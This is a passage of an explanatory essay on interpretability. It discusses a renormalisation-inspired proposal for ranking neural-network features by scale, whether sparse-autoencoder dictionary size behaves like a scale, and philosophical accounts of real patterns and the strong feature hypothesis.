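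Now suppose a weak magnetic field pushes every magnet upwards. Averaging over a magnet transfers its bias to its neighbours, so the effective field nearly doubles in the first round. Physicists call a quantity relevant if it grows under coarse-graining and irrelevant if it shrinks. Here the field grows while the alignment strength shrinks, so a field that hardly affects one magnet can determine which way most of a long row points.

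In a neural network, relevance would also depend on which behaviour we want to predict. The difference between a labrador and a poodle may not affect whether a model writes "animal", but it matters when the model names the breed. Greenspan and colleagues therefore want a method that takes a set of features, a notion of scale, a behaviour to preserve and a permitted error. It should return a smaller set of features, ranked by relevance, and a bound on the influence of everything it left out.

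The method also needs a cutoff, the finest detail it keeps. Ideally, this would match the trained network's own cutoff, which Greenspan and colleagues think shows up in directions along which activations hardly vary. If a network distinguishes breeds of dog but not individual dogs, a tool that merges the breeds gives a coarse but possibly valid description. A tool that separates individual dogs would be describing differences the network doesn't use.

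The most ambitious part of the proposal is separation of scales, a guarantee that discarded details can't change the chosen behaviour by much. If *X* measures that behaviour and **a** is the activation, we want

$$|X(\mathbf{a}+\boldsymbol{\delta})-X(\mathbf{a})|\le\varepsilon$$

for every permitted change **δ** in the discarded directions. Suppose *X* is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, the weights have a total length of 0.02 in the discarded directions, and **δ** has a length of at most 5. Then *X* can change by at most 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. Real networks aren't linear, so their bounds would be much harder to prove.

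Average reconstruction error gives no such guarantee. An effect that averages 0.001 over a million tokens could be 100 on ten of them and zero on the rest. Greenspan and colleagues want to rule out cases like this because dangerous behaviour may be rare. They expect to get probabilistic bounds before strict ones, and initially only in toy models or under restricted conditions.

Physics also shows how coarse-graining can go wrong. Removing magnets from a two-dimensional grid in the same way gives an exact description, but one in which distant magnets interact directly. Deleting those interactions makes the description simple again but no longer preserves the measurements exactly. Some quantities are also "dangerously irrelevant", meaning they shrink under coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour. Ranking features by size and discarding the smallest could therefore remove one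 that matters.

### Why dictionary size isn't the scale they want

Greenspan and colleagues compare enlarging an SAE to moving to a finer resolution, as when a "scientist" latent splits into latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. But they treat SAE dimension as a control setting, like a network's width or learning rate, not as the scale they are looking for. The right scale, if there is one, probably combines several quantities, such as noise level, text length and the amount of variation along each direction.

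One argument that features have an intrinsic order from coarse to fine is that two SAE designs produce similar orderings. Matryoshka SAEs learn coarse features in their small inner dictionaries, and MP-SAE tends to select coarse features first. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because both designs favour latents that explain a lot by themselves. MP-SAE also had more absorption than an ordinary TopK SAE on GPT-2, so the two designs don't always produce the same hierarchy.

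The programme is still a proposal. Greenspan and colleagues would like to build a toy model of how features combine across scales and a general tool for extracting them, but they leave both for future work. The future work they list includes synthetic datasets with a known hierarchy and a candidate scale based on how text is split into tokens. These could help with tests, but neither bounds the effect that discarded details can have in a language model.

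Some related methods already work on small problems. One discards parameter directions that the data can't resolve, and its developers have demonstrated it on a toy autoencoder. Another generates recognisable handwritten digits from statistics that involve at most three points at a time. But success on digits may not carry over to language. *Renormalization Redux*, an earlier post about the same approach, notes that very simple statistical methods can learn this digit dataset. In the comments, one of the post's authors calls that "a big accident".

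A field theorist who commented on the post asked what the cutoff would be in a neural network and what would justify it. The reply suggested the ratio of the network's depth to its width and a cutoff based on the data, but said nobody had worked out how the two fit together. Another commenter objected that we can't tell what matters by looking only inside a network. In this commenter's view, measuring effects on the next token isn't enough, because a model's text may go off on a tangent and then return to the topic, and a good summary might leave the tangent out.

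Measuring relevance against a chosen behaviour partly answers this objection, but someone still has to choose the behaviour. Like Leask and colleagues' advice, the proposal therefore depends on the researcher's purpose. But Greenspan and colleagues want the purpose, the permitted error and the network to determine the level of detail, so that nobody has to find it by trying several dictionaries.

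### Do activations have anything like blurring?

Blurring links the scales of an image because every pixel has neighbours to average with. The 768 entries of a GPT-2 activation have no such order, so averaging adjacent entries would be meaningless. Other operations could take its place:

| Operation | What it removes | Do two steps combine into one? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding Gaussian noise to activations | Differences that are small compared with the noise | Yes, variances add |
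| Averaging over nearby tokens with Gaussian weights | Changes over short stretches of text | Yes, variances add |
| Keeping only the directions with the most variance | Directions along which activations vary little | Yes, keeping 100 and then 10 is the same as keeping 10 |

Adding noise is the closest match to renormalisation. Greenspan and colleagues consider diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, one of its clearest analogues in AI. High noise leaves only an image's overall composition, while low noise also preserves edges and textures. They caution that the parallel with physics is incomplete, and that language models, unlike diffusion models, aren't explicitly trained to work through an ordered series of scales.

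Adding Gaussian noise to activations removes the smallest differences first, and these aren't always the narrowest distinctions. If two equally common groups form tight clusters a distance *D* apart, the noise merges their two peaks into one when its standard deviation reaches *D*/2. Suppose dogs differ from other animals by 1, and labradors differ from other dogs by 0.3. The breeds merge at a noise level of 0.15 and the animals at 0.5, so the narrower distinction disappears first, as we would want. But if the "labrador" direction also has length 1, as in the earlier examples, both distinctions disappear at the same noise level.

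The other two operations have similar problems. Averaging over a whole article may preserve a very narrow topic such as beryllium, and a direction with little variance may still determine the model's answer. It is therefore harder to find an operation whose scale corresponds to how broad a concept is than to find one that simply links scales.

Meta-SAEs learn directions similar to those of an ordinary SAE of about the same size, which is the closest thing to a link between dictionary size and scale. Training a large dictionary on activations and then a small one on the large dictionary gives roughly the same result as training the small one on activations directly. If this held across many sizes and models, it would be some evidence that dictionary size behaves like a scale. But the existing result comes from one GPT-2 dictionary, and a meta-SAE counts every latent equally, however rarely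 it fires.

If no suitable operation links dictionaries of different sizes, researchers can still test a latent by intervening on the network, and their choice of dictionary needn't be arbitrary. But they can't calculate what a finding at one size implies at another, so they have to check each size separately. They also lose a way of catching errors. Koenderink could call a blob in a blurred image spurious if nothing in the sharper image caused it. Without such an operation, a broad latent with no counterpart in a larger dictionary could be an artefact of the small dictionary or a real feature that the larger one has split.

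### Real patterns

Philosophers have asked a similar question about beliefs, animals and other things that don't appear in a description of fundamental particles. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) argues that a pattern is real if it gives a shorter description of some data than listing every element. His main illustration is a set of pictures, each with ten rows of 90 black or white dots, made from the same pattern of bars with different amounts of noise.

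Listing every dot in one picture takes 900 bits. Instead, we can describe the bars in a few bits and then list the exceptions. By standard information theory, the exceptions need at least 73 bits on average if 1% of the dots are wrong, 422 bits if 10% are, and 730 bits if 25% are. At 50% they need all 900 bits, so describing the bars saves nothing and there is no pattern left. Two people can track different patterns in the same picture, one simple with many exceptions and the other complicated with few, and both patterns can be real.

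On this view, a broad "dog" latent with gaps and a set of breed latents could both be real patterns in a network's activations. But a precise definition doesn't make a latent real. Dennett's example is his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. It has an exact location but doesn't help predict anything. A latent could likewise reappear in every training run without helping to predict what the network does.

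Many patterns pass Dennett's test. McAllister raises a related problem in the philosophy of science. James Bogen and James Woodward hold that the world has relatively few phenomena, but data contain many patterns, so they need a way to tell which patterns are evidence of a phenomenon. McAllister argues that they gave no coherent answer. SAE researchers have the same problem whenever two dictionaries describe the activations about equally well.

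James Ladyman and Don Ross use a stricter test in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007). A pattern must support predictions about cases we haven't observed, and it must carry information that we can't get more efficiently from other patterns. Separate latents for colours and shapes do better on this test than combined ones, because they can also represent a combination of colour and shape that never appeared in training. This reason to prefer them doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

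To make such comparisons precise, Manolo Martínez and a co-author derive a test from conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data given other information. We could use it to measure how much a "labrador" latent adds to a description that already has a "dog" latent. No general method can compute this complexity exactly, so researchers would have to approximate it.

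Ladyman and Ross also argue that what exists is relative to scale. In their view there are no cats at the scale of quantum physics and no mountains at the scale of astrophysics. They mean physical scales at which we can measure the world, while dictionary size is a setting of the researcher's tool. Before using their view to support the claim that an SAE feature exists at 16,384 latents but not at 65,536, someone would have to show that changing the dictionary size corresponds to changing the scale of something in the network.

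### Is the network made of features at all?

Every view so far assumes that features can describe much of what a network does. Lewis Smith questions this assumption in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). He separates a weak claim, that networks represent many properties as directions, from a strong one, that such directions are the building blocks of everything a network does. He thinks the weak claim has considerable evidence but the strong one is much more speculative. Finding more directions does little to confirm the strong claim, because it doesn't show that the rest of what the network does is also built from directions.

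If the strong claim is false, even a collection of dictionaries of every size won't give a complete account of the network, because changing a dictionary's size doesn't add the kinds of component it leaves out. Greenspan and colleagues allow for this, since their definition of a feature includes components that aren't directions in activation space. Leask and colleagues' advice doesn't depend on the strong claim either, because an incomplete dictionary can still be useful.

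In the comments on his post, Smith says that evidence against the strong claim would be a mechanism that is hard to express in terms of directions with specific functions. He adds that people could always rescue the claim by using "feature" more vaguely. "True at that scale" could become a similar excuse, because if a latent disappears in a larger dictionary, a researcher can always say afterwards that the finding applied only to the smaller one. To make their claim testable, the researcher would have to say beforehand which dictionary sizes it covers and what result would count against it.
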